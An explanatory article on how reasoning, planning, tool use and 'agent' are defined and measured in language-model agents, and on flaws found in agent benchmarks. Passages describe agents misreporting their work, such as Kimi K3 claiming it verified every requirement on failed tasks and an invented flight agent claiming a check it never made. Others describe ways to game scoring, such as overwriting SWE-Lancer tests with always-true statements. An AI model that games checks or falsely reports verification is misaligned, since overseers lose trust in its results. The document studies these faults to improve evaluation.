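# How reasoning, planning and tool use are defined and measured in AI agents

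## What an agent does and what it takes to measure it

An AI agent is a language model that repeatedly chooses actions and sees their results as it works toward a goal. Agents fix bugs in large software projects, run command-line programs, and operate websites and desktop applications. Their developers and the researchers who test them describe them in everyday words for human thinking, saying that they reason, plan, use tools, read documents, learn from feedback, explore alternatives and judge their own work. Researchers can measure what each of these words describes in several ways, which often give conflicting results for the same agent.

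People have long disputed what "agent" means, but the programmer Willison (2025) argued in *I think “agent” may finally have a widely enough agreed upon definition* that engineers had mostly settled on a short definition: "An LLM agent runs tools in a loop to achieve a goal." LLM stands for large language model, and the words "tools" and "loop" describe most of how the agent works.

### The model and its harness

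A language model takes in text and predicts the next token, which is a word or part of one. Software adds that token to the text and runs the model again, repeating the process to produce sentences and pages. The model outputs only text, so it cannot open a web page or change a booking on its own. The software around the model, called the harness, makes these actions possible. *Harnesses That Improve Themselves* (2026) describes the harness as turning single-step prediction into sustained work over many turns.

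*What Does a Harness Buy?* (Liu and Han, 2026) describes a coding agent's harness as the standing instructions at the top of the text, the tools the model can call, the way results come back, and the way the conversation is shortened when it grows too long. *MedicalHarness* (2026), which compares agents on medical tasks, defines a harness formally as a triple of procedures, h = (C, U, T). C selects what the model sees at each turn, U carries out the model's response and prepares the next turn, and T ends the run. An agent is the pair (m, h) of a model m and a harness h. Its attempt at a task x leaves a record τ, which the task's scoring rule turns into a score between 0 and 1, Y = R<sub>x</sub>(τ). This score measures the model and harness together and does not separate their contributions.

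A tool call is a request that the model writes in a fixed format, for instance the name of a search function and the words to search for. *Don't Blame the Large Language Model* (2026) describes a control flow in which the harness determines at each turn whether the agent should give a final answer or call a tool. If the agent should call a tool, the harness runs the tool and adds the result to the model's next input.

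A trace is the full record of one run, including the agent's text, its actions and the results it received. *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a guide from Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, distinguishes the trace from the outcome, which is the final state of the environment. The environment is whatever the agent's actions can inspect or change, such as a database or a website. A flight-booking agent may end its trace by saying the flight is booked, but the outcome is whether a reservation exists in the database.

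Researchers disagree about how much the harness affects an agent's score. In *Finding the Right Fit*, Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026) ran five models in several harnesses on 63 hard command-line tasks. In the OpenHands harness, Claude Opus 5 solved 36 tasks and GPT-6 Astra solved 31. In PI, a leaner harness, Claude solved 19 and GPT solved 38. However, each task counted once, and agents vary from run to run. Liu and Han measured that variation on the 45 hardest tasks of a software-repair benchmark. Swapping the harness changed the result on 13% of tasks at the median, and so did rerunning an unchanged agent. Claude's five-task lead in OpenHands could therefore easily be noise, but its 19-task deficit in PI is much harder to attribute to chance. Liu and Han still found large effects in particular pairings of model and harness, in opposite directions for different models.

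A pair of runs from Li and colleagues shows that the harness can determine whether a model appears able to recover from errors. The model, Kimi K3, had to move a text box in an image, and in both runs it wrote a script that left the image editor waiting forever. One harness, PI, sets no default time limit on commands, so the model received no further output and the run ended at its 40-minute deadline. The other harness stopped the command after 300 seconds and returned a timeout message. The model then worked out that its script lacked a quit command, found that the image already existed, checked it and passed.

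### Thought, action and observation

Most agents now work in a loop that grew out of chain-of-thought prompting. In *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Wei, Wang and colleagues (2022) gave models a few solved problems before the one they had to answer. Ordinary prompts of this kind gave only questions and answers, but theirs also included the steps. In one example, Roger has 5 tennis balls and buys 2 cans of 3, so the solution adds 5 + 6 to get 11. The model then had to work out how many apples a cafeteria had after starting with 23, using 20 and buying 6. It answered 27 with the ordinary prompt, but with the worked example it wrote out its own steps and reached the correct answer, 9. Such intermediate text before an answer or an action is called a chain of thought. On GSM8K, a benchmark of school mathematics problems, the method more than doubled the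 scores of the largest models.

Two control experiments narrowed down the cause. In one, the model wrote a row of dots in place of the steps, which gave it extra tokens to compute with but no content. In the other, it wrote the steps after the answer. Both scored about the same as ordinary prompting, so to help, the steps had to have content and come before the answer. This is decent evidence that the text helps, but weaker evidence about what happens inside the model. Wei and colleagues said that fully explaining the computation behind an answer remained an open question. They also read 50 chains that ended in a correct answer and found two that had reached it by coincidence, through faulty steps.

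*ReAct* (Yao, Zhao and colleagues, 2022) puts actions between the thoughts. In the paper's notation, an agent at time t has a context c<sub>t</sub>, which holds every observation and action so far, and chooses its next action a<sub>t</sub> from a set A. ReAct enlarges that set to A ∪ L, where L is the space of language. An action from L is a thought. Its only effect is to join the context and so influence what the model writes next; it doesn't change the environment or return an observation.

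A worked example that the researchers wrote for the prompt goes through the loop several times. The agent is asked for the elevation range of the area that the eastern sector of the Colorado orogeny, an episode of mountain building, extends into. In its first thought, the agent plans to search for the orogeny, find the area, and then find its elevation. Its first action is a Wikipedia search, and the observation is the start of an article that does not mention the eastern sector. The agent notes this in its next thought and looks up "eastern sector", and the observation names the High Plains. A search for "High Plains" returns only a notice that the name covers two regions. In its next thought, the agent picks the one in the United States. The new search gives 1,800 to 7,000 feet, and the agent finishes with that answer.

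In the paper that introduced the loop, which used 2022 models, the thoughts helped most on tasks where the agent had to act. In ALFWorld, a text game set in a simulated household, the best ReAct prompt succeeded in 71% of games, against 45% for the best prompt with actions alone. On WebShop, a mock shopping site, the success rates were 40.0% and 30.1%. On HotpotQA, whose questions need facts from two or more Wikipedia passages, ReAct scored 27.4%, slightly below plain chain of thought at 29.4%. Among the failures that Yao and colleagues read, invented facts or thoughts accounted for 56% of chain of thought's and none of ReAct's. Reasoning errors, which included repeating the same thought and action over and over, accounted for 47% of ReAct's failures and 16% of chain of thought's. Whether ReAct reasoned better therefore depended on the task and the type of error measured.

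Later designs added branching paths (Tree of Thoughts) or written self-criticism (Reflexion and Self-Refine), but most agents still run the basic cycle of thought, action and observation.

### Turning a word into a measurement

An operational definition specifies which observation or measurement decides whether a term applies. The idea goes back to the physicist Percy Bridgman, who created pressures so high that every existing gauge broke down, so he had reason to ask what a stated pressure meant. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Operationalism* (2009), Bridgman proposed in 1927 that a concept is nothing more than the operations that measure it. On this view, a ruler and a timed beam of light measure two different concepts, and agreement between their results is only a practical reason to call both "length".

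Few philosophers now accept that as a theory of meaning, but researchers still state the operations they use to measure a concept. Hunger shows both the use and the limits of doing so. The psychologist Edward Tolman, who studied problem solving in rats, measured hunger as the time since the last feeding. Anyone with a clock can apply that definition and get the same result. But two people who last ate at noon get the same score at six o'clock, even if one spent the afternoon at a desk and the other carrying bricks. Cronbach and Meehl (1955) point out in *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests* that a researcher who thinks of hunger as a need of the body will not accept elapsed time as its equivalent, because it doesn't account for the energy spent.

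Construct validity is the degree to which a test measures the ability it is said to measure. The question of validity arises only when a term means more than the measurement, as "reasoning" and "planning" always do. For example, we can ask how well the time since a person's last meal measures hunger because "hunger" means more than that time.

No single experiment settles such a question. Cronbach and Meehl imagined a test whose scores correlate with how much students' palms sweat when they are told they have failed an exam. The test might measure proneness to anxiety or academic ambition. If the scores also correlate with friends' ratings of tenseness, but hardly at all with career aims or social class, anxiety is the better explanation. The case for an explanation rests on a pattern of results, including the absence of correlations that a rival explanation predicts.

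*Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) applies this to tests of language models. It divides a benchmark into a phenomenon, a task that stands in for it, a metric that scores the task, and the claim someone makes from the result. For GSM8K, the phenomenon is multi-step mathematical reasoning, the task is answering school word problems, and the metric is an exact match with the right answer. Because the steps aren't scored, the two lucky chains that Wei and colleagues found would earn full marks. A task can also require other things, such as background knowledge or a strict output format, and then a low score may have little to do with reasoning. Bean and colleagues advise test makers to start with a precise operational definition and, where people disagree about a term, to say at least what it excludes, for example that repeating memorised answers is not reasoning.

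### An invented run

Suppose a user asks an agent to move a Thursday flight to Friday for under $100 in total. This example is invented, but real traces contain the same kinds of steps.

1. The agent writes a plan: read the fare rules, find flights, change the booking, check it.
2. It opens the fare rules, which set a $40 change fee.
3. It finds two Friday flights, costing $70 and $50 more than the booked one.
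4. It mentions both and picks the first.
5. It calls the change tool with a mistyped booking code and gets an error.
6. It corrects the code, and the change goes through at $110.
7. It says it has checked that the total is under $100.

Loosely speaking, the agent planned, read a document, used tools, weighed alternatives, took feedback and evaluated itself. It still failed, because the other flight would have cost $90 with the fee.

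Whether this run counts as a failure depends on what the scoring program checks. A program that only looks in the database for a Friday reservation would pass it, but one that also compares the price with the user's limit would fail it. A single run also can't show how often the agent would make the same mistake.

Step 1 contains a sensible list, and the later steps follow its order. Is that enough to count as planning, or must the plan also meet the budget if carried out? Would the agent have acted differently without the plan?

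The fee was in the text that the model received after step 2. Whether the agent "read" it depends on whether opening the page is enough or the $40 has to affect the choice in step 4. The trace doesn't show why the agent made that choice. It may have compared $70 with $100 and left out the fee, added the fare and fee incorrectly, or taken whichever flight came first. These are different faults, and only the second is an arithmetic error. If the agent had picked the cheaper flight, it would still be an open question whether that one choice showed reasoning or whether the agent would also have to choose correctly when the fee and fares change.

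Naming two flights is weak evidence that an agent weighed them. Stronger evidence would show that the agent compared them and could have chosen the second.

Tool use can be measured by counting failed and successful calls, which gives this agent one of each, or by judging whether the successful call was the right one to make. The use of feedback is just as hard to measure. The agent responded to the error message about the booking code but not to the $110 that came back in step 6, which was more important feedback. It is therefore unclear whether the agent learns from feedback or only retries when a tool reports an error.

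The last step has close parallels in real runs. Li and colleagues examined 45 tasks that Kimi K3 had failed in one harness. In 35 of them the agent ended with a final report, and each time it said it had verified every requirement. In the invented run, the agent also claims a check, but the trace shows no action between the $110 charge and that claim that could have been one.

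## How researchers define the terms

In the invented flight run, the agent opened the fare rules, wrote a plan and called a tool to change the booking. Whether each step counts as tool use, reasoning or planning depends on whose definitions we use. Survey papers make the disagreements easy to see, because sorting hundreds of systems into categories means deciding where each one belongs.

### Two definitions of a tool

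Mialon, Dessì and colleagues (2023), in *Augmented Language Models*, defined reasoning, tools and acting separately. Reasoning means breaking a complex task into subtasks that the model can solve more easily, alone or with tools. A tool is an external module, typically called using a rule or a special token, whose output is added to the model's context. Acting means calling a tool that affects the virtual or physical world and observing the result. A document retriever and a robotic arm are both tools, but only using the arm counts as acting, because it affects the physical world.

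They immediately loosened their definition of acting, saying that they would sometimes describe any tool call as an action, even one without an outside effect. Their examples of acting include web search, which normally changes nothing on the web. They loosened it for a practical reason, which is that the model does the same thing either way. It writes Python code both to solve an equation and to move a robotic arm, and the difference is what the code controls.

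Wang, Cheng and colleagues (2024) noted in *What Are Tools Anyway?* that papers used "tool" in different ways, and proposed a single definition. They defined a tool as "a function interface to a computer program that runs externally to the LM", which the language model uses by writing the function call and its inputs. They took the idea that a tool is external from research on animals, which treats a tool as an object in the environment that the animal manipulates. They added that a tool must be a function, which takes an input and gives an output. For example, a function called plus_one turns 1 into 2.

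Wang and colleagues describe their definition of a tool as somewhat broader than the 2023 definition by Mialon and colleagues. It includes tools that return nothing, such as one that plays a song, while Mialon and colleagues expect a tool's output to be added to the model's context. But their definition is also narrower in one respect, because they want the model to write the call rather than allowing a fixed rule to trigger the tool, as Mialon and colleagues do.

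That difference matters for retrieval-augmented generation, in which software finds documents relevant to a question and adds them to the model's input. In the simplest version, the harness fetches the documents before the model writes anything. The retriever is then a tool under the 2023 definition, but not under a literal reading of the 2024 one, because the model never called it. Yet Wang and colleagues, citing the 2023 survey, say that retrieval-augmented systems can be seen as using a retriever tool, which doesn't quite fit their own 2024 definition.

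Researchers also divide tools by what they do. Perception tools collect information, such as the current time. Action tools change the environment, for instance by posting on a website. Computation tools, such as a calculator, work out a result without necessarily collecting information or changing the environment. A tool can belong to several classes. SQL, a language for querying databases, can compute a square root, read a list of names or add a row to a table. To count how often an agent changed its environment, a researcher therefore has to check the content of each call, not just the tool's name.

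### Search engines, other models and thinking tools

A search engine is a tool under both definitions. Wang and colleagues class it as both computation, because it compares documents with the query, and perception, because it brings back pages from the web. Liu, Wei and colleagues (2026), in a survey of what they call agentic reasoning, instead list search and tool use as separate core abilities. *AI Agent Systems* (Xu, 2026) counts search and databases as tools but describes retrieval as both a tool operation and a memory operation.

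Liu and colleagues use "search" to mean both looking up information and exploring possible lines of thought, as in the branching method Tree of Thoughts. An agent that opens ten web pages and one that compares ten candidate plans are therefore both searching, but testing one ability gives little evidence about the other.

Mialon and colleagues count calling another model as tool use and cover it in their chapter on tools and acting. Wang and colleagues' definition also includes such calls, because it requires only a program with a function interface, and that program can run a neural network. They doubt that such calls often help, though, because the second model may be no better at translation or summarisation than the one that calls it. Liu and colleagues use a separate category, collective reasoning, for arrangements in which several models work together, for example as manager, worker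 and critic. If one model sends a draft to another and gets criticism back, we could record the exchange as a tool call or as a conversation between two agents, and the trace might look the same.

The thinking tool, which lets a model write down a thought as a tool call, is the most borderline case under this definition. In a survey of models embedded in multi-step software, Lin, Sheng and colleagues (2024) adopt Wang and colleagues' definition and conclude that a tool "can be virtually anything", including a scratch pad for thinking or a request to the user. The thinking tool technically meets the definition because a program receives the call. But the model writes the thought, and nothing outside the model perceives, changes or computes anything of substance.

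A sentence of reasoning that an agent writes through a thinking tool counts as a tool call, but ReAct would classify the same sentence as a thought. An agent's count of tool calls can therefore rise just because its harness offers a thinking tool. Researchers who compare tool use across harnesses should exclude these calls or report them separately.

### Reading a document

When the flight agent opens the fare rules, it might be using a tool, retrieving a memory or simply receiving input. *Cognitive Architectures for Language Agents* (2023) offers the most worked-out way to tell these apart. It borrows from cognitive architectures, an older line of AI research that described a mind as a set of memories and procedures. External actions, which it calls grounding, deal with the outside world. Internal actions deal with the agent's memories, and there are three of them:

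- Retrieval reads from long-term memory into working memory, which holds the information for the current decision.
- Reasoning processes what is in working memory and writes the result back there.
- Learning writes to long-term memory.

Search engines and calculators count as external because they are "single-use" digital environments. Looking up the fare rules is therefore retrieval if they are in the agent's own memory, and an external action if they are on the airline's website.

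Wikipedia is harder to classify because an agent can treat it as a store of knowledge or as a website. The paper classifies it by who controls it. The live Wikipedia is an external environment because other people can change it without warning, but an offline copy that only the agent can edit is internal memory. Running code likewise counts as reasoning if it happens in the agent's own enclosed environment and as an external action if it happens on an outside machine.

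The distinction between retrieving a memory and acting on the world makes sense for a designer, who has to worry about pages that change unexpectedly. It is awkward for a tester, because two agents could send the same query and get the same paragraph back, yet fall into different categories. The tester would need to know how each system was built to tell them apart.

The user could also have pasted the fare rules into the request. The agent would then make no call and retrieve nothing, but it would still have to account for the $40 fee. Whether the booking stays under budget depends on what the agent does with the text once it has it, which *Cognitive Architectures for Language Agents* classifies as reasoning. A test that only checks whether the agent opened the right page measures the step before this reasoning.

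### One call or several

*Evaluation and Benchmarking of LLM Agents* (Mohammadi, Li and colleagues, 2025) defines tool use as calling a single tool, and planning as choosing several tools and putting them in order. Tests of tool use check whether the agent was right to call a tool at all, chose the right one, and filled in the inputs correctly.

Wang and colleagues classify nested tool calls as complex tool usage. In one of their examples, the agent finds the local time in Pittsburgh and passes the result to a weather tool, all in one line. Under Mohammadi and colleagues' definition, that line should count as a small plan because it uses two tools in a fixed order. Mialon and colleagues would probably call the choice of steps reasoning, since they define reasoning as breaking up a task and describe it as "akin to planning". Liu and colleagues treat planning, search and tool use as parts of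 reasoning.

Mohammadi and colleagues describe benchmarks that represent the correct sequence of tools as a reference graph, where nodes are tools and edges are the links between them. Node F1 measures how well the agent chooses tools, and Edge F1 measures how well it links them. F1 combines precision (P), the share of the agent's choices that are in the reference graph, with recall (R), the share of the reference graph that the agent chose: F1 = 2PR/(P + R).

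Suppose the reference for the flight task is to read the rules, find flights and then change the booking. An agent that finds flights, changes the booking and only then reads the rules has chosen all three tools, so its Node F1 is 1. Only one of its two links, from finding flights to changing the booking, is among the two in the reference, so its precision, recall and Edge F1 are all 0.5. The lower score is appropriate because the agent paid the fee before reading the rules about it.

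The agent in the original run would do better. It called the tools in the reference order, not counting its retry after the mistyped code, so it would score 1 on both measures. Its planning would be perfect under this definition, even though it went over budget. Researchers in automated planning use a stricter definition, which requires a plan to reach the goal.

The terms also overlap in T-Eval, one of the benchmarks that Mohammadi and colleagues cover. It scores planning by comparing the tools that an agent predicts with a reference set, and reasoning by comparing the agent's next tool call with the expected one at each step. Tests of tool use also check whether the agent selected the right tool. Choosing the right tool can therefore raise an agent's scores for tool use, planning and reasoning. If the three scores are correlated across models, that may be partly because they measure nearly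 the same thing.

### What counts as reasoning

The oldest definitions treat reasoning as drawing conclusions from premises. Mialon and colleagues similarly describe reasoning in general as the ability to make inferences using evidence and logic. Under these definitions, the conclusion has to rest on the premises. Wei and colleagues found two chains of thought that reached the correct answer by luck, and these would not count as reasoning.

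Other definitions equate reasoning with producing intermediate steps. Mialon and colleagues suggest a "more pragmatic" definition, under which reasoning is giving the model more computation steps before it answers. Reasoning defined this way is easy to measure, but the definition is too broad. It would include the rows of dots in Wei and colleagues' control experiment, although the dots didn't help the model answer.

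Liu and colleagues put the steps into a formula. At time t, the agent has a history h<sub>t</sub>, produces a reasoning trace z<sub>t</sub> and then chooses an action a<sub>t</sub>. The probability of a particular pair of thought and action is

π(z<sub>t</sub>, a<sub>t</sub> | h<sub>t</sub>) = π<sub>reason</sub>(z<sub>t</sub> | h<sub>t</sub>) · π<sub>exec</sub>(a<sub>t</sub> | h<sub>t</sub>, z<sub>t</sub>).

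The first factor is the internal thought and the second is the external action, which includes tool calls. This seems inconsistent with the rest of the survey, which treats tool use as part of reasoning. The survey also allows z<sub>t</sub> to stay unwritten, so a tester who has only the text of a run may be unable to observe it.

A third approach tests whether the agent can solve problems that take several steps. Mialon and colleagues mainly define reasoning as breaking a task into subtasks, which leads naturally to tests of this kind. They mention a model that correctly gives the dates of a celebrity's birth and death but gets the person's age wrong because it fails to combine them. Final answers are easy to score, which helps explain why so many benchmarks use them.

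In the flight task, an agent can meet one of these definitions without meeting another. An agent that books the cheaper flight without writing anything down has solved the problem but shown no steps. Another might write that $40 plus $50 is $90, conclude that the second flight fits the budget, and then book the first. It has shown its steps, and its conclusion follows from the premises, but it has failed the task.

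Højer (2025), in *On the Notion that Language Models Reason*, argues that the use of the word "reasoning" has become unclear. One of the main examples is a 2023 survey by Huang and Chang, which defines reasoning as a logical and systematic process and later adds "informal reasoning", which relies on intuition, experience and common sense. Together, the two definitions cover almost any way of reaching an answer. Højer also reviews the papers that popularized the word and concludes that it now describes the format of a model's output, a long text before the answer, and no longer a logical process.

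Højer also claims that language models do not reason as the term is usually defined. Mathematically, a model is a Markov kernel, a rule that gives a probability distribution over the next token for each context x. Training fits these probabilities to the data but does not enforce logic. Højer proposes two measures of how closely a model's output follows logic. First, if t rewords a text without changing its logic, the distributions for x and t(x) should differ by at most a small ε. Second, if y follows from x by a rule of logic, the model should give y a probability of at least 1 − δ, where δ is small. Højer would call what models do "inference" instead of "reasoning".

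The claim about usage is convincing, but the mathematical argument proves less than Højer wants. Any program that reads a text of limited length and returns a next token fits the description of a Markov kernel, even one that applies the rules of logic without error, because the description covers only inputs and outputs. The word "inference" would not clear things up much either. In statistics it means going from a sample to a generalisation, and in logic it means drawing a conclusion from premises, which is the sense Højer wants to avoid.

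Mialon and colleagues acknowledged in 2023 that using the word "reasoning" might be an abuse of language, but they kept it because it was widely used.

### What counts as an agent

"Agent" was a disputed word long before language models. In *Intelligent agents* (1995), Wooldridge and Jennings cited the computer scientist Carl Hewitt's remark that the question "what is an agent?" embarrasses agent researchers just as "what is intelligence?" embarrasses the rest of AI. They warned that without discussion "agent" might become a "noise" term, open to misuse. They described a weak notion of an agent, which covers systems that work without direct intervention, communicate, respond to their surroundings and take initiative, and a stronger notion that adds human concepts such as belief and intention.

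Bent (2025), in *The Term 'Agent' Has Been Diluted Beyond Utility and Requires Redefinition*, thinks the dilution is now serious. Bent's example is a pair of papers from a single AI conference. In one, the agents are language models arranged in a hierarchy to make medical decisions. In the other, they are systems that learn by trial and error to play hide and seek. Bent proposes three minimum criteria for an agent:

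1. It can take actions that change its environment in a meaningful, lasting and measurable way.
2. It pursues goals through several steps of planning and action, and adapts them to its environment.
3. It keeps an up-to-date representation of the state of its environment, which persists between interactions.

Simple chatbots and basic classifiers don't pass, but a language model with tools might, depending on how its developers built it. Systems that pass are graded on five dimensions: interaction with the environment, goal complexity, consistency over time, learning and autonomy.

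Read strictly, the first criterion excludes the ReAct agent that answered questions from Wikipedia, because it changed nothing there. It would also exclude any research assistant that only reads. Wang and colleagues use a textbook definition, in which an agent perceives its environment and acts on it, and they accept a system that has only perception tools. By their definition, the ReAct agent qualifies, but a model with only a calculator arguably doesn't. Both can be agents under Willison's short definition.

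Bent also applies the framework somewhat unevenly. Bent says static expert systems, which answer from fixed rules, fall short partly because they don't learn. But learning is not one of the three minimum criteria, and Bent counts a robot vacuum cleaner as an agent while saying it cannot improve with experience. The second criterion also depends on "planning", which has no settled definition.

The OECD, an intergovernmental organisation, compared existing definitions before describing its own understanding of the terms. Its report, *The agentic AI landscape and its conceptual foundations* (2026), identifies the features mentioned most often in those definitions and maps them to the OECD's definition of an AI system. According to PPC Land's *OECD maps what agentic AI actually is*, a trade-press account, all 18 sources in the comparison mention objectives and outputs, but only 4 mention data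 or input. Every agent needs input, so most people probably take it for granted. Features that are mentioned more often therefore aren't necessarily more important to an agent.

The OECD also separates "AI agent" from "agentic AI". Its accompanying article, *Can we create a clear understanding of what agentic AI is*, describes an AI agent as a system that perceives and acts with some autonomy, using tools as needed. Agentic AI generally consists of several coordinated agents that divide up tasks and work for long periods with little supervision. Liu and colleagues use "agentic" more broadly, applying it to single agents as well.

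### The case for loose terms

Just before their warning, Wooldridge and Jennings stated the opposing view: if many people are building interesting and useful applications, it hardly matters that they disagree on "potentially trivial terminological details". Bent considers a similar objection, that strict boundaries could stifle creativity and exclude valuable research, and replies that the confusion now does more harm than the flexibility does good. I think both sides have a point, but about different activities. Inconsistent terms, such as calling a retriever a tool at one time and a memory at another, do little harm to someone building an agent, but someone comparing two scores for "tool use" can be badly misled if one covers single calls and the other covers whole sequences.

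A premature standard is riskiest where legal duties depend on it. *Mind the Gap* (2026), a comparison of eleven regulatory and policy frameworks, argues that poor definitions of agentic AI create safe harbours for the design decisions that determine whether a system causes harm. The OECD's distinction could have this effect if a regulator copied it into a rule. A single agent that worked alone for days with access to a company's payments might not count as agentic AI, while a group of small agents sorting email might. The OECD offers its distinction as an aid to understanding, and it would need more work before it could serve as a legal definition.

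Researchers can avoid much of the confusion without agreeing on a standard. For example, they can state in a paper that "tool use" means single calls, that calls to a thinking tool don't count, and that documents in the prompt count as input. Readers who disagree with these choices can still interpret the score.

Even if researchers agreed on every definition, they would still need to establish whether any of them describes something real in a model. Wooldridge and Jennings quote the computer scientist Yoav Shoham, who pointed out that we can coherently describe a light switch as a very cooperative agent. On this description, the switch passes current whenever it believes we want it to, and we tell it what we want by flicking it. The description fits everything the switch does, but we gain nothing from it because we already have a simpler account of how the switch works. We mostly lack such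 an account of language models. A model's tool calls can match a reference plan whether it worked out their order in advance or chose them one at a time. To tell which happened, researchers have to look inside the model for what caused the calls.

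## What reviews of agent benchmarks found

Companies keep the inner workings of their strongest models private, so outsiders mostly judge agents by benchmarks. Since 2025, several researchers have examined these benchmarks and found that many rely on disputed definitions. On one benchmark, an agent that did nothing scored higher than a working agent.

### How benchmark papers define their terms

Bean and colleagues reviewed the widest range of benchmarks. They started with 46,114 papers from leading conferences on machine learning and language processing, searched them for keywords, and used a language model to screen out irrelevant ones. Twenty-nine experts then read the remaining 522 and kept 445, each of which introduced or substantially changed a benchmark for language models. Only some of these benchmarks test agents.

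Of the 445 papers, 78.2% define the ability they measure. The reviewers considered 47.8% of those definitions contested, meaning that the term has many possible definitions or no clear one. Only about 41% of the papers (78.2% × 52.2%) therefore give an uncontested definition.

The papers treat the ability they measure as a combination of smaller ones in 61.2% of cases. The skills required by one benchmark of "agentic capabilities" include recognising what the user wants and producing output in a fixed structure. Two agents with opposite strengths could get the same total, so Bean and colleagues recommend measuring the parts separately.

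Only 16.0% of the papers use uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. In the others, readers can't easily tell a real lead from the kind of run-to-run variation that Liu and Han measured in coding agents. About half (53.4%) offer some evidence that their benchmark is valid, but that count includes papers whose authors only suggest that their design captures users' intentions better.

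The reviewers also disagreed with one another fairly often. Two of them independently coded each paper in a random sample of 46, and their mean agreement was 0.524 on the Brennan–Prediger kappa. This statistic corrects for chance:

κ = (p − 1/q) / (1 − 1/q),

where p is the share of cases in which the reviewers agree and q is the number of possible answers. A kappa of 0 means agreement at the level of chance, and 1 means perfect agreement. On a yes-or-no question, 0.524 would mean that the reviewers gave the same answer 76% of the time. The share of contested definitions depends heavily on judgement, so another team might well get a different figure. The share that report uncertainty is probably more secure, since a reader can simply look for error bars or a test.

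The review also leaves out benchmarks that companies released without peer review, and its papers end in 2024.

### Two conditions for a valid score

Agents' tasks are harder to score than multiple-choice questions, because an agent may leave behind an edited file or a changed database instead of a single answer. Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*, set two conditions for such a score to be meaningful:

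- **Task validity:** an agent can solve the task if and only if it has the ability that the benchmark is supposed to measure.
- **Outcome validity:** the scoring program passes an attempt if and only if the agent solved the task.

If both conditions hold, a pass shows that the agent has the ability and a failure shows that it doesn't. No real benchmark fully meets this standard, since capable agents sometimes fail by bad luck, but the standard helps locate faults. Zhu and colleagues based the Agentic Benchmark Checklist on these conditions and applied it to ten popular benchmarks. Seven violated task validity, seven violated outcome validity, and all ten had weaknesses in how they reported results.

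KernelBench violates outcome validity. Agents write programs for graphics processors, and the benchmark compares each program's output with that of a correct program on random inputs. The test varies the numbers in those inputs but not their shape or memory layout, so programs that would fail on other shapes or layouts still pass. Zhu and colleagues estimate that this inflates the share of programs counted as correct by about 31 percentage points.

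Agents instead score too low on OSWorld, which tests them on desktop tasks. Its scoring program looks for particular elements in the code of live websites, and the sites have changed since its developers wrote it. This broke 13 of the 46 tasks in the Chrome browser section and lowered the best open-source agent's score there by 28 points.

SWE-Lancer, a benchmark of software jobs, keeps its tests in a password-protected archive on the machine where the agent works. The agent can't read the tests without the password, but it can list the files and overwrite them. By replacing each test with a statement that is always true, such as 1 = 1, an agent could score 100% without completing any job. This doesn't show that any published score was obtained this way.

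Zhu and colleagues also used the checklist to repair CVE-Bench, which tests whether agents can exploit security flaws in websites. In one kind of attack, the agent inserts a SLEEP command into a database query and learns about the database's contents from the delay. The scoring program only searched the database log for the word SLEEP, so an agent could pass by writing the word even if the command never ran. This error inflated scores by 32.5%.

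### The agent that did nothing

The best-known case comes from τ-bench (tau-bench), which simulates customer service for an airline and a shop. The agent talks to a simulated customer, follows a written policy and uses tools to change bookings or orders. A program then compares the final database with the correct one.

Some customers ask for things that the policy forbids, such as a change to a non-refundable ticket. The agent should refuse, so the correct final database is the same as the initial one. An agent that returns only empty responses also passes these tasks, because it never changes the database. Zhu and colleagues found that such an agent passes 38% of the airline tasks and 6% of the retail tasks. An agent built on GPT-4o, a 2024 OpenAI model, scored 35% on the airline tasks. It presumably completed some bookings that the empty-response agent could not, but the overall score does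 not show this.

Zhu and colleagues present the fault as a failure of task validity in their introduction, but later list it under checks for outcome validity. Either classification is defensible, depending on what counts as solving the task. If the agent only has to leave the database in the right state, the idle agent solved the task without being able to apply the airline's rules, so the task is at fault. If the agent must recognise that the rules forbid the request, the idle agent did not solve the task, and the scoring program was wrong to pass it.

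The current version still seems to have this fault. *𝜏³-Bench*, Sierra's announcement of a new release, describes corrections to wrong answers and ambiguous tasks but does not mention idle agents. According to *When Should an Agent Refresh?* (2026), the March 2026 release still scores airline tasks by checking the database and any required output. An idle agent should therefore still pass every airline task that requires no database change and no particular output. For most retail tasks, the score now also depends on a language model that checks statements about the conversation, but only 40 of the 114 retail tasks list any such statements. The 38% figure may have changed, because the release altered many of the tasks.

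Besides idle agents, faulty tasks are also a problem. Princeton HAL's *τ-bench (airline, original)*, a page on a public leaderboard for agents, lists known faults in 24 of the original 50 airline tasks, including wrong answer keys and contradictions with the policy. The leaderboard offers the other 26 as a separate, cleaner test.

*Policy Loopholes in Agent Evaluation* (Cao, 2026) traced some of the problems to the airline policy itself. One rule forbids changes to basic economy flights, and another lets passengers upgrade their cabin, but the policy doesn't say whether an agent may upgrade the ticket first and then change the flight. Some agents do this and others refuse. Either choice is reasonable, but the answer key accepts only one.

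Seven airline tasks contained this kind of ambiguity. GPT-5 succeeded in 32.1% of its attempts at them and 64.5% at the rest, while the success rates of two weaker models were only about five percentage points lower on the ambiguous tasks. Cao argues that if these tasks were simply harder, the strongest model's success rate should have dropped the least. This evidence is suggestive but limited, because each model made only 28 attempts at the seven tasks.

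The new release changed 29 of the 50 airline tasks, including all seven. Its developers edited the customers' instructions and the expected actions but not the policy. As a result, the answer key now allows the upgrade trick in one task and forbids it in another.

### Agreement between raters

When no program can decide whether an agent succeeded, people or language models read the trace and label it. Researchers then need to know how often independent raters agree, but the raw percentage of agreement can mislead. If 90% of runs fail, and two raters who haven't read any of them each label 90% as failures at random, they will agree on about 82% of the runs (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1).

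Caban (2026), in *Measurement Without Validity*, examined 55 papers on agent evaluation and found that 26 include no chance-corrected measure of rater agreement. This count is fairly reliable, since three language models independently coded the same papers and Krippendorff's alpha for their answers and Caban's was 0.834. Alpha equals 1 − D<sub>o</sub>/D<sub>e</sub>, where D<sub>o</sub> is the observed disagreement and D<sub>e</sub> is the disagreement expected by chance.

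Caban also concludes that about 80% of the papers use an unsuitable statistic, report one incompletely or give none. This figure is much less certain, because agreement between the raters (alpha) fell to 0.549 when they judged whether a paper used its statistic correctly. The raters' estimates ranged from 60.7% to 84.4%. The language models also had to quote supporting sentences from the papers, and 8–10% of these quotations did not appear in them.

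Caban chose the papers by hand to cover different types of failure, so 26 of 55 is not an estimate for the whole field. The 26 include the original papers on τ-bench, OSWorld and SWE-bench, a benchmark of real software issues. These benchmarks score agents with fixed programs, so there is no agreement between raters to measure, but their developers could still have compared the programs' scores with the judgments of human experts.

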